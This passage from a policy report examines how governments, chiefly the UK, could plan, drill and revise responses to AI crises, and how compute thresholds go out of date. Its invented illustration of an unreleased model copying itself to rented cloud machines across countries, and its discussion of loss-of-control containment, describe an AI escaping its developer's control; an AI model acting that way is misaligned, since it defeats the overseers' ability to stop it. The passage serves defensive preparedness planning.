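### How the 2026 pilot chose its scenarios

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a small pilot of capability-based planning for AI crises. They chose four classes of threat and gave each class three axes with two possible values each, which makes eight combinations per class. They then looked for a scenario to fit each combination.

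| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many people have the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or hasn't begun to improve itself repeatedly |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised actor | AI acts alone or a person approves |
| Biological | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised actor | Few or many people have the AI |
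| Cyber | Intended or unintended | Few or many people have the AI | AI acts alone or a person approves |

One combination in the cyber class is an intentional attack using an AI that few people have, with a person approving each step. A spy agency's operation would fit. The opposite combination might be thousands of customers' AI agents breaking into systems that nobody asked them to enter. A team that wrote down scenarios as they came to mind might have thought only of the spy agency's operation.

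None of the chosen axes records which country the computers are in, although Mengesha and colleagues note that a government can cut off computing power more easily on its own territory. The computers' location could determine whether the UK can take an action at all.

When several scenarios fit a combination, the team preferred the more severe ones. A capability that helps in half the scenarios therefore won't necessarily help in half of real crises. The number of scenarios also varies within the paper. Four classes of eight would make 32, but the results refer to 28 in some places and 29 in others.

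### Rating one capability

In the pilot, each response capability is a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means cutting off AI models that are already running. The team listed 65 such pairs.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented machines at a cloud company. After 6 hours its developer notices and calls the government. After 20 hours the copies are still at that company, but after 30 hours they are running at a dozen companies in five countries. These details and the ratings below are invented, but the steps follow the paper's method.

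The rater first decides when the government would use the capability. This is the earliest moment at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. In the first few hours the government doesn't know, so the rater judges the action at hour 6, in this order:

| Criterion | Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes | The copies are running outside the developer's control |
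| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome, from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major)? | 3 | Every copy is at one company |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes | The developer can't switch off another company's machines |
| Externalities | How much harm would the action itself do, from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe)? | 2 | Other customers lose their service for days |
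| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without preparation? | No | It would have to find the right engineers, identify the machines and issue an order by hour 20 |

The rater judges the last criterion at hour 20 because the action becomes less effective after that. This gives an unprepared government as much time as the scenario allows.

Raters also assume that the government lacks the capabilities that would come before the one they are rating and has those that would come after it. Here the government has no monitoring of its own, so it waits for the developer's call, but it can clean up the machines afterwards. This keeps a weakness in one capability from lowering the ratings of the others.

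The next step is to apply a decision rule, which sets out the conditions a capability has to meet before the government prepares it. Different rules suit governments with different priorities. If the invented scenario threatens a global catastrophe but not human extinction, the results are:

| Rule | What the capability must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects | Pass |
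| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | Pass |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, and cost only money and effort | Fail, because other customers lose their service |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute | Pass |
| Worst-case | Help at least partly, and have no substitute, in an existential scenario | Fail, because the scenario isn't existential |

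The planner repeats this for every scenario and ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they pass. None of these rules accounts for whether the government could improvise a capability when it is needed. A finance ministry would want to add that condition, since there is less reason to pay in advance for something officials could improvise.

### What the pilot found

The two forms of coordination that ranked highest under most of the rules were "institutional mobilization", which means getting the government's own institutions to act, and joint action with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds up, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept. They recommend the inexpensive steps of choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts it has with AI companies and allied regulators.

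The agreement between the rules means less than it seems to, because four of the five require the same minimum effectiveness. The order changed under the decisive-only rule, which requires more. Institutional mobilization passed in 4% of scenarios, or about one of the 28, and containing deployed models passed in 32%, or about nine. Mobilizing institutions helps in almost any crisis, but usually someone also has to shut something down.

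The loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. In at least one, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute, whereas the biological scenarios needed few of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a single gap would make the whole response fail. A government with an independent 90% chance of performing each of 12 indispensable functions would have a 28% chance of performing them all. At 99% each, the chance would be 89%.

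That conclusion is probably too strong, because the "necessary" criterion allows only yes or no. A government that shut down most copies of a model but missed a few would fail by that standard, yet it might gain weeks. The definition also counts a capability as necessary if other indispensable measures depend on it, which makes long lists more likely.

The team also compared what each class of scenario would require with what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber. These differences are plausible, since countries already have hospitals and cyber security agencies, while no government has had to recapture an escaped AI model.

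Preparing for existential scenarios added only four capabilities to the list: containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Containing deployed systems was decisive in about nine scenarios, but only seven scenarios in total count as existential, so at least that capability seems useful in lesser crises too.

These results are very weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the raters were the same people who had built the scenarios. Changing a single rating could have moved the 4% for institutional mobilization to zero or 7%. For actions that no state has ever tried, the ratings are informed guesses. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative and offer the numbers to illustrate the method.

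A government has the resources to do a proper version. Pairing 28 scenarios with 65 capabilities gives 1,820 pairs to rate. At ten minutes each, that is about 300 hours, or eight working weeks for one expert. Twenty experts could each rate a quarter of the pairs in two weeks, which would give every pair five ratings. Mengesha and colleagues also tried using language models as raters, but say researchers would first have to check the models' ratings against expert judgement.

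Even a complete version would only show what a government should be able to do. It would not set triggers or measure what a particular government can already do.

### What the UK can already do

In the UK's National Capabilities Assessment, officials judge how well the government could respond to its worst-case planning scenarios. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, the government set up a dedicated team to challenge the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science.

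The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office says only that it is dealing with the "systemic findings". Outsiders can't tell how well the government did, or whether any of the 23 capabilities would work against an AI agent. The assessment starts from the planning scenarios, and the public risk register lists AI as a chronic risk, so officials may never have had to consider an escaped model. Mengesha and colleagues call the assessment the UK's only current way to prepare for an acute AI crisis, but found nobody responsible for working out what AI crises would require.

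Independent expert panels may provide a second check from outside government. The Cabinet Office tried them out in December 2025, and they will eventually examine its preparations for risks that affect the whole of society. A panel could use a set of AI scenarios like the pilot's without waiting for a new entry in the risk register.

### What the UK is paying for

The largest recent investment is in biology. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £165 million for AI biosecurity, with £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

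This fits the lesson of the flu plan, because both capabilities are useful against a natural outbreak as well as an attack. They don't replace measures to prevent an attack, so the health minister in the invented plan would still need inspectors to check that DNA suppliers were screening their orders.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million, twice the government's contribution, mostly in computing and credits for using their models. The lab's work therefore depends on continued access to American models. If, during an outbreak, the US government issued another order like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026, British scientists could lose some of their main tools. The lab should probably keep a fallback model on computers in the UK, even if it is less capable.

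For cyber defence, the government has promised £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". Two earlier pilots helped departments find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. These programmes reduce the number of ways a human or AI attacker can get in.

Preparations for dealing with an agent that does get in are less advanced. The Cabinet Office said in October that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were looking at how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and that this would require "new expertise and capabilities", but it did not specify which. A scenario exercise like the pilot's could produce a list of them, with costs and dates.

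### Gaps in detection and containment

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), describes what such a list would have to cover. It divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment, and finds gaps in all three. Experts disagree about which signs would show that people were losing control of an AI system. Companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when an incident should become an emergency. Ordinary cyber defences such as firewalls might not contain an advanced system, especially if it had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

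More money would help a government hire investigators, but it can't buy a containment method that nobody has invented. Chatham House argues that governing AI may require technical tools that don't yet exist at scale. It wants developers to build in "kill switches", which shut down or pause a system, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous. An order to shut down a model is much easier to enforce if the developer has already built and tested a way to do it. Neither kill switches nor circuit breakers would help much with a stolen copy that a criminal had modified.

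*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that technical expertise in the United States was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". CNAS wants the federal government to build the capacity to understand what AI can do, change policy quickly and be ready for incidents. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would lead on AI risks across federal agencies, with enough money to do so. CNAS also recommends writing contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, bringing AI companies into the groups that respond to cyberattacks, and reviewing every significant incident.

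CNAS supports the Trump administration's preference for light regulation, and argues that preparing for AI disasters would help keep regulation light. A government that hasn't practised its response might react to a disaster with sweeping restrictions, which could set AI back as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. This argument could persuade people who would reject most other AI safety measures.

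### Building contacts before a crisis

Some historical evidence also supports the pilot's emphasis on coordination. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House's work on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 as evidence that governments built their response networks during crises rather than beforehand.

Chatham House's advice on preparing for an AI crisis starts from the observation that crises tend to put existing mechanisms to use rather than create new ones. Governments should make contacts early even where a treaty or agency already exists, because the people who have to work together may never have met.

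During WannaCry, technical experts in different countries could work together outside the usual diplomatic channels. Chatham House suggests giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and forming rapid-response teams from the institutes of allied countries, which already test models together. It also recommends emergency channels that include energy and telecoms companies as well as AI developers. Private companies hold most of the information about AI systems, so a government without these channels may spend the first hours of a crisis finding out what has happened.

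### What exercises can reveal

Trying to use a contact list can reveal gaps in it. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a scenario and explain what they would do at each stage. These exercises are cheap and quickly show when two departments both think they are in charge or when everyone is relying on the same expert.

A live drill tests whether a cloud company is able to shut down a program when asked, which participants in a tabletop exercise may assume without checking. The AI Security Institute might run a harmless program on rented machines and then, at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, give the duty officer one clue to its location. The government would learn how long it took to find the right machines, whether the company accepted the order, and how many other customers lost their service.

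Drills also let drafters measure the lead time instead of guessing it. In the earlier hospital example, if a trial at a few hospitals showed that the work took 13 months instead of 8, the highest safe trigger would fall from 10 hours to 5.

An exercise can't reveal a need that its scenario leaves out, as Cygnus showed. Participants also know that nobody will lose a job or an election over a simulated order, so they may decide faster than they would in a real crisis. Organisers can partly correct for this by changing the scenario each time and having outsiders write it.

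Officials also need the lessons from an exercise soon enough to use them. In autumn 2025 the UK ran Exercise PEGASUS, its largest pandemic exercise, over three main days. The early findings informed a strategy in March 2026, but the Cabinet Office aims to publish the full report only in winter 2026, about a year after the exercise. AI models can improve a great deal in that time, so several small drills a year would probably teach officials more about AI than one very large exercise.

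The government has committed to a national home defence exercise in 2027, which it expects to involve hundreds of officials. Including an AI agent in the scenario would add little to the cost and would test whether the people who run COBR can work with the people who understand AI models.

### The case for general resilience

A government could instead put more of its effort into making society harder to damage by any threat. Researchers at RAND are asking which "no regret" investments would benefit societies today whether or not a new risk appears. General measures also make sense if AI changes society only as fast as organisations adopt it, because governments would usually have time to adapt.

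A hospital that can treat patients without its computers is safer from criminals, escaped AI agents and ordinary software faults. The 4,500 civil servants whom the Cabinet Office has trained in crisis management since 2023 would be useful in a flood as well as an AI emergency. This extends the reasoning behind the pilot's no-regret rule from government to the rest of society.

Suppose a country faces ten equally damaging dangers, each with a 2% chance of occurring. For the same money, it can buy general measures that cut the damage from all ten by 10%, or a specialised defence that cuts the damage from one of them by 80%. The general measures prevent more expected damage, by a ratio of 2 to 1.6. But if the chance of that one danger is 3%, the specialised defence is better, by 2.4 to 2.1. The choice depends on a difference of one percentage point, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI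 disaster that precisely.

Speed is a stronger argument for specialised capabilities. Attackers don't have to wait for adoption, and in one of the summer's incidents AI agents carried out thousands of actions within hours. Resilience would limit the damage from such an attack, but someone would still have to stop it.

Resilience is also hard to turn into a target. The UK's abandoned 2030 target for cyber resilience was probably too broad, because it covered every public body. A narrower target would be easier to check. For example, the target could be for every major hospital to show by the end of 2028, in a test not announced to staff, that it can run its emergency department for 72 hours without its main computer systems.

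## Reviewing and revising the plan

A hospital target for the end of 2028 depends on guesses about what AI models will be able to do by then. Some of those guesses will be wrong, so officials need a regular procedure for checking them and changing the plan.

### A review step by step

In the invented plan for DNA suppliers, the trigger went off in March 2027, when 22% of novices finished the laboratory task. The six-monthly review that October might go like this:

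1. Collect the readings. In September, 20 of 60 novices finished the task. That is 33%, up from 27% in June, but with so few people the true share is probably somewhere between 23% and 46%. Officials record this range, the AI model that the novices used and the last date on which they accepted new evidence.
2. Compare the results with the target. Suppliers refused 68% of disguised test orders, up from 60% in April. At that pace they will refuse about 88% by the end of 2028, and the target is 95%. Many suppliers haven't installed the screening software yet, so officials ask each of them for a date.
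3. Test whether the triggers still fit. The share of successful novices is growing by five or six percentage points every three months, which would take it to the critical level of 50% around June 2028. The plan assumed that screening would be running by April 2028, but suppliers now expect to need until July. The trigger has also gone off already, so nothing in the plan obliges anyone to act if novices do better still. The reviewers add a second trigger at 40%, at which the minister suspends sales by any supplier that isn't screening.
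4. Record the decisions, including decisions to change nothing. The reviewers raise the lead time from 12 months to 15 and keep the 95% target. They write down their reasons and any disagreements.
5. Reissue the plan with a new version number, a list of the changes and the date on which each takes effect. Earlier versions stay online.

Reviewers also have to check whether they are still measuring the right thing. If criminals could buy a machine that prints DNA, they wouldn't need a supplier, so the danger could grow even as the suppliers' refusal rate reached 95%. The straight-line forecast in step 3 is a guess, since a single new model could raise the share of novices who succeed above 50%.

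The record in step 4 matters most when something goes wrong later. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) propose a similar record for comparing the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. They treat each policy as a dated version of a set of documents, tie each score to the provision that supports it, note missing evidence and give a cut-off date. If a review recorded the same details, an auditor could tell whether officials had ignored a reading or had not yet received it.

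The plan should also require officials to judge each reading against the trigger in force when the testers took the reading. Otherwise a minister who received the 22% result could raise the trigger to 25% before signing anything.

### Why a plan needs both scheduled and event-driven reviews

Scheduled reviews catch problems that set off no trigger. If the laboratory that runs the novice trials loses its funding, for example, no results arrive, so no trigger goes off. A scheduled review catches this because somebody has to ask for the figures. It also catches slow changes, such as suppliers moving abroad a few at a time.

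Other changes need to be made before the next scheduled review. With yearly reviews, an event at a random time would go unreviewed for six months on average. A success rate can jump with a single new model, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy network.

A plan should list the events that require a review, because a promise to revise "as needed" leaves the decision to officials who may be busy or may not want to reopen the subject. The list might include:

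- a trigger going off
- a serious near miss
- a test that has become too easy to measure the newest models
- a new estimate of a doubling time that differs from the plan's by more than a quarter
- the abolition of a department that has duties under the plan

Under this list, Britain would have had to hold at least two reviews in the first seven months of 2026, one after AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time by about 40% in February and another after the government abolished DSIT in July. An event-driven review can be short if it covers only the affected rows of the plan. The scheduled review then covers every row, including those nobody has had a reason to check.

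### How far an indicator moves between reviews

An indicator that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(n/T) in the n months between two reviews. The table uses AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks, roughly five months.

| Time between versions | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | The novice trials in the invented plan |
| Just under 7 months | 2.5 times | Japan's first and second AI plans |
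| 1 year | 5.3 times | The UK resilience plan's implementation report |
| 18 months | 12 times | The UK's National Risk Register, January 2025 to July 2026 |
| 31 months | 74 times | The UK's AI scenarios, November 2023 to June 2026 |
| 3 years | 147 times | South Korea's AI master plan |

The real gap is usually longer, because the evidence gets older while officials write the report. If a yearly report uses evidence that is three months old at publication, that evidence is 15 months old when the next report replaces it. Over those 15 months, the indicator grows eightfold.

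Long intervals between reviews are most harmful when a plan has no triggers. In the invented plan, a reading taken every three months can require the minister to act before the next review, so a slightly late review may not matter. None of the documents in the table's last five rows has such a trigger for AI. Officials can respond to new evidence before the next version appears, but these documents don't require them to.

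Some parts of a plan can be reviewed less often than others. The number of hospitals that can work without computers, for example, changes slowly, so a yearly check would probably be enough. Reviewing everything every three months would take up the time of the people carrying out the plan.

The UK's resilience plan is an example of a yearly review cycle. The Cabinet Office report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and lists, under each of three objectives, what departments have done and what they will do next. It doesn't mark each commitment as met or missed. It covers AI in one paragraph on longer-term challenges, which ends with a promise to "continue to explore" them. The national risk assessment behind the plan suits fast-moving subjects better because officials update individual risks on a rolling basis instead of waiting to redo the whole assessment.

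### Japan's yearly plan

Japan's AI law of 2025 requires the government to have a basic plan for AI but sets no schedule for revising it. Under the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), a headquarters drafts the plan, the Cabinet decides on it and the prime minister publishes it without delay. Changes go through the same steps. The government must also review the law itself, again with no set date.

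In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government promises to review and revise the plan "as needed, in principle annually". This wording allows for both scheduled and event-driven reviews, but it doesn't define which events would trigger a review. Because the promise is in the plan rather than the law, a later Cabinet could remove it at the next revision.

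So far the government has moved faster than it promised. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. The draft of the second is dated 19 June 2026, the headquarters approved it on 10 July, and the final text is dated 14 July. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* attributes the early review to rapid advances in AI, and says the drafters had cyberattacks and models such as Claude Mythos in mind. But in December the government already hoped to revise the plan in the summer, to add a road map with an investment target, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025).

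Japan's procedure is weaker at comparing results with targets. In both versions of the plan, the government promises that it "will set appropriate benchmarks". In October 2026 the government's expert panel was still turning to a working group on indicators, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). Officials therefore seem to have revised the first plan without agreed measures of whether it was working. They could see that AI had changed, but readers of the second plan can't tell how much of the first had succeeded.

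The next revision is already under way. 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), a page from the prime minister's office, reports that on 22 October the chief cabinet secretary told ministers he wanted an interim summary by the end of the year on how AI should transform government and industry. He left stronger AI governance for the new year, when it should lead to changes in the relevant plans, so a short revision cycle doesn't guarantee that safety is addressed early. He did also ask for continued work on the AI law and on Japan's AI Safety Institute.

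### South Korea's three-year plan

South Korea sets the interval by law. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the science minister must establish a master plan for AI every three years, together with other ministries, though in the OECD's summary the minister "may" do so, which would make the plan optional. A statutory duty is harder for a new government to drop than Japan's promise, but three years is a long time for a plan dealing with AI capabilities.

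The law itself has changed much faster. Legislators amended it before it took effect on 22 January 2026, and some of the changes start six months after promulgation, as Digital Today reported. The science ministry then set up a group of more than 40 experts to propose further improvements. The ministry also gave companies a grace period of at least a year to limit confusion.

South Korea also has an AI Action Plan with 99 tasks. In August, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chair of the national AI strategy committee, promised that the committee would check whether the plan leads to real projects, investment and industrial growth (안, 2026, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집"*). Such checks could partly make up for the three-year gap, but they would have to cover safety as well, because a plan can attract investment without improving safety.

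### The UK's AI scenarios for 2030

The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030, though not a plan, show which parts of a document about AI go out of date. Officials wrote the first set for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. They chose five "critical uncertainties", meaning important factors that were hard to predict: how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would behave towards each other. They set two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five.

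The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* has a cover date of January 2024. It warns that it was written quickly and that parts "may also soon become dated". When the government published it in April 2025, about 17 months after the summit, it still called Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google had dropped more than a year earlier.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios. It kept the method and the 2030 date. The scenarios still leave out UK government policy so that officials can test policies against them. The team kept the uncertainties almost unchanged after deciding that they still covered the main questions. Following comments from peer reviewers, it made job losses a sixth uncertainty and moved limits on AI development, such as a shortage of computing power, under capability.

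The team entirely rewrote the evidence behind the uncertainties, using new research, expert workshops and peer review, and wrote five new scenarios. The first version noted that many experts considered existential risks very unlikely, with few plausible ways for them to happen. But one of the key findings in 2026 is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments don't intervene.

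The questions therefore stayed relevant much longer than the answers. "How rapidly will AI improve?" was a sensible question in both years, but a description of the best models was out of date within months. Drafters of a living plan could keep the aims, procedures and responsibilities in the main text and put the evidence, doubling times and trigger levels in an annex, which officials could replace every three months without reopening the main text.

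A team that reviews its own categories may be inclined to keep them, and here outside reviewers prompted the changes. Because the end date is fixed, each update also looks less far ahead. The first scenarios covered about seven years and the second set about four, so the next will probably need a later end date.

No timetable prompted the update. The foreword attributes it to advances in AI, rising investment and use, and changes in geopolitics. These are good reasons, but they were also good reasons a year earlier. A rule that the evidence be no more than six months old would have forced an update before the first set was published.

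### Who should carry out the review

If the responsible department reviews the plan, it already has the measurements and the staff, and it can change a trigger within days. But it is also judging its own work, as the UK government does on its dashboard for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In Japan, the headquarters that drafts the AI plan also follows up on it. The prime minister leads the headquarters and every Cabinet minister is a member, so it has the authority to fix problems but is unlikely to embarrass the government. It can consult an expert panel, but the plan doesn't require it to follow the panel's advice.

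An independent body has less reason to be lenient about a plan than the officials who wrote it. The Cabinet Office is setting up expert panels to examine its emergency preparations. The panels will read documents, interview officials and send recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the lead department. Their effect will depend largely on whether they publish their findings and whether anyone has to respond.

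The UK's Climate Change Act offers a stronger model for review. An independent committee reports to Parliament on the government's progress by 30 June each year, and the government must reply by 15 October. A similar law for AI would have to deal with secret test results, and its committee would need staff who could interpret them. Most people with that skill work for AI companies or for the AI Security Institute, which carries out part of the plan.

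Parliament can question ministers in public, which no expert panel can do. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of members of both Houses, called for annual progress updates on that strategy and related ones such as the Resilience Action Plan, with the first to accompany the government's reply. It also asked for a published list of the ministers responsible for each commitment and regular reports from lead departments. These demands cover national security as a whole, not AI in particular. But the committee objected that DSIT, then responsible for AI, had declined to send a minister to its inquiry.

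The government's reply gave the committee only part of what it wanted. Ministers promised to keep making an annual statement to Parliament on resilience and offered progress updates in public or confidential sessions. They said they had assigned lead departments for each objective internally, but didn't agree to publish a list of named ministers. The resilience plan's yearly report followed in July. The committee can use it to ask about missed deadlines, but will have to work out for itself which commitments are late and whom to question.

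This exchange took almost three months, from the committee's report on 27 March to the publication of the reply on 24 June. An indicator that doubles every five months grows by about half in that time. Parliament is therefore too slow to set trigger levels, but it is well placed to ask once a year why a minister ignored one. It would be sensible for the department to update the readings every three months and for an independent body to publish a yearly assessment, on which ministers would answer questions in Parliament by a fixed date.

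### Adaptive regulation and its cost

Legal scholars call the underlying idea adaptive regulation. A regulator makes an early rule, collects evidence on how it works and revises it at planned intervals, instead of waiting for complete information and then making a lasting rule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) argues that this approach should be the default for new technologies. It gives four reasons why they are hard to regulate: little is known about them at first, they keep changing, they may have extreme effects, and people react to the rules.

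Regular revision deals with the first two problems but helps less with extreme effects, because a regulator can't correct a mistake that has already caused a catastrophe. For these, the paper recommends specifying the extreme outcome in advance and using scenarios to imagine how it might happen. It also recommends that governments prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it, because companies are likely to get round some rules.

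The main drawback of frequent revision is that people can't rely on the rules. Suppose a DNA supplier spends £6 million on screening software to meet a new standard. That works out at £2 million a year if the standard lasts three years, but £12 million a year if the government replaces it every six months and the supplier has to start again each time. Suppliers that expect another change may also put off complying, and the smallest may leave the market.

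Delaying a deadline can put companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage. As Prabhakar and colleagues note, the EU has revised the schedule for several obligations on high-risk AI systems. A company that had already paid to meet the earlier dates gained nothing over a competitor that waited, and both may expect the next deadline to move too.

Governments know that plans need updating but that companies also need predictability. In November 2026 South Korea's AI strategy committee discussed a common direction for ministries writing or amending laws that affect AI. *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (조, 2026) quotes Vice Chair Ha as saying that companies should be able to predict the rules. In Britain, the joint committee asked the government for a list of technologies that the UK needs to control itself. Ministers replied that any published list "risks becoming outdated", but also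 that businesses "need clarity and certainty to invest". They decided not to publish a list and pointed businesses to broader strategies instead, which leaves ministers free to change their minds but gives companies much less to plan around.

A living plan can avoid part of this cost because many of its triggers bind only the government. If officials lower the level at which a minister must start hiring inspectors, no company has to buy new software. The government can make such changes every three months. Rules that bind companies could change on one or two fixed dates a year, with notice, unless there is an emergency.

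Companies can also cope with a changing number if they know how officials will set it. The Bank of England reviews interest rates eight times a year, and businesses can plan around this because they know the dates and the inflation target. A government could publish the formula behind a trigger, so that developers could calculate from each new doubling time where the trigger would move. Adjusting to a new trigger may still be harder than adjusting to a new interest rate, because developers may have to rebuild a laboratory.

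Notice periods and grace periods make change easier for companies, but they add to the lead time, so the government has to act earlier. An indicator that doubles every five months grows more than fivefold during a one-year grace period like South Korea's.

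## Why plans go out of date or are not followed

Officials can review a plan on schedule and still track a measure that no longer reflects the danger. A new government may cancel the plan before its first review, or ministers may weaken a promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

### When an indicator stops tracking the risk

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers began using it in 2023 because larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models, and developers know roughly how large a run will be before starting it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. It also advises regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

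Two training-compute thresholds became standard. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which gives its developer extra safety duties. In the US, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California later put the 10^26 threshold into SB 53. 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach 10^25 in 12 days and 10^26 in almost four months.

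On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less", and cites a clarification that the figure also covers the later stages of training.

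A model can therefore be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under California law. According to the National Law Review, developers must produce a transparency report for each new frontier model, so the state could not have required one for most of these models. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that "most" is not all, and that Anthropic's strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have been trained above the threshold. The EU's threshold has probably held up better, since a model trained with half of 10^26 operations is still at five times that level.

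Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many different tests on one scale, estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes this many after t years:

> 10^26 × 6^(−t)

The result falls below 10^25 after about 15 months and below 3 × 10^24 after two years. The estimate is rough, and the compute needed probably falls faster for some capabilities than for others. But even at half that rate, a threshold from October 2023 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2026.

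Developers also use compute differently now. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that when officials drafted the EU Act, pretraining (the first stage of training) accounted for 90–99% of total compute. Developers have since relied more on artificial training data and on distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then distills it into a small one with 5 × 10^24. The small model might be nearly as good at hacking, but it would fall below both thresholds unless the rules also counted the compute used to train the large one. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that models can also gain ability by "reasoning" for longer when they answer.

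A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and many of those will be unremarkable by then. The paper also considers a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would capture a steadier number of models, but it would rise with every record run and so miss even more of the small, capable ones.

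The problem extends to proposed international agreements to limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN thinks Kaplan's figure is bad news for these agreements, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that training a model as good as Claude Fable 5 would still take 10^26 operations, even with this year's better methods. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, his reply would hold for only about a year.

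### Updating a compute threshold

In the EU, the European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. The AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission had not used this power by July 2025, when its guidelines for general-purpose models still gave 10^25.

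The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its capabilities and number of users. This is probably the more useful power, because if one small model turns out to be very good at hacking, the Commission can apply the rules to that model without applying them to dozens of harmless ones.

California's procedure is slower because the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the definition of a frontier model. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change it, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust a definition but removed that power from the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

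Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department's review should look for definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria but is hard for outsiders to verify, since they had overestimated Anthropic's compute. Capability tests can't be applied before training because nobody knows a model's score before it exists. The criteria therefore favour keeping compute, perhaps with a lower threshold.

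SB 53 also limits its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, and auditors already check revenue. But it exempts small companies from these duties, even one that gives away a dangerous model.

The best remedy is probably to keep compute as a filter and regularly test models that fall below the threshold. Every six months, a government institute could test the three most capable models just below it. If any of them completed a task that the plan treats as dangerous, the threshold would drop below that model's compute within 30 days. Capability tests also go out of date, as Kinniment and colleagues found with the newest models. The plan could therefore give every indicator an expiry date, after which officials couldn't rely on it until someone showed that it still tracked the danger.

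### Scenarios that no longer fit

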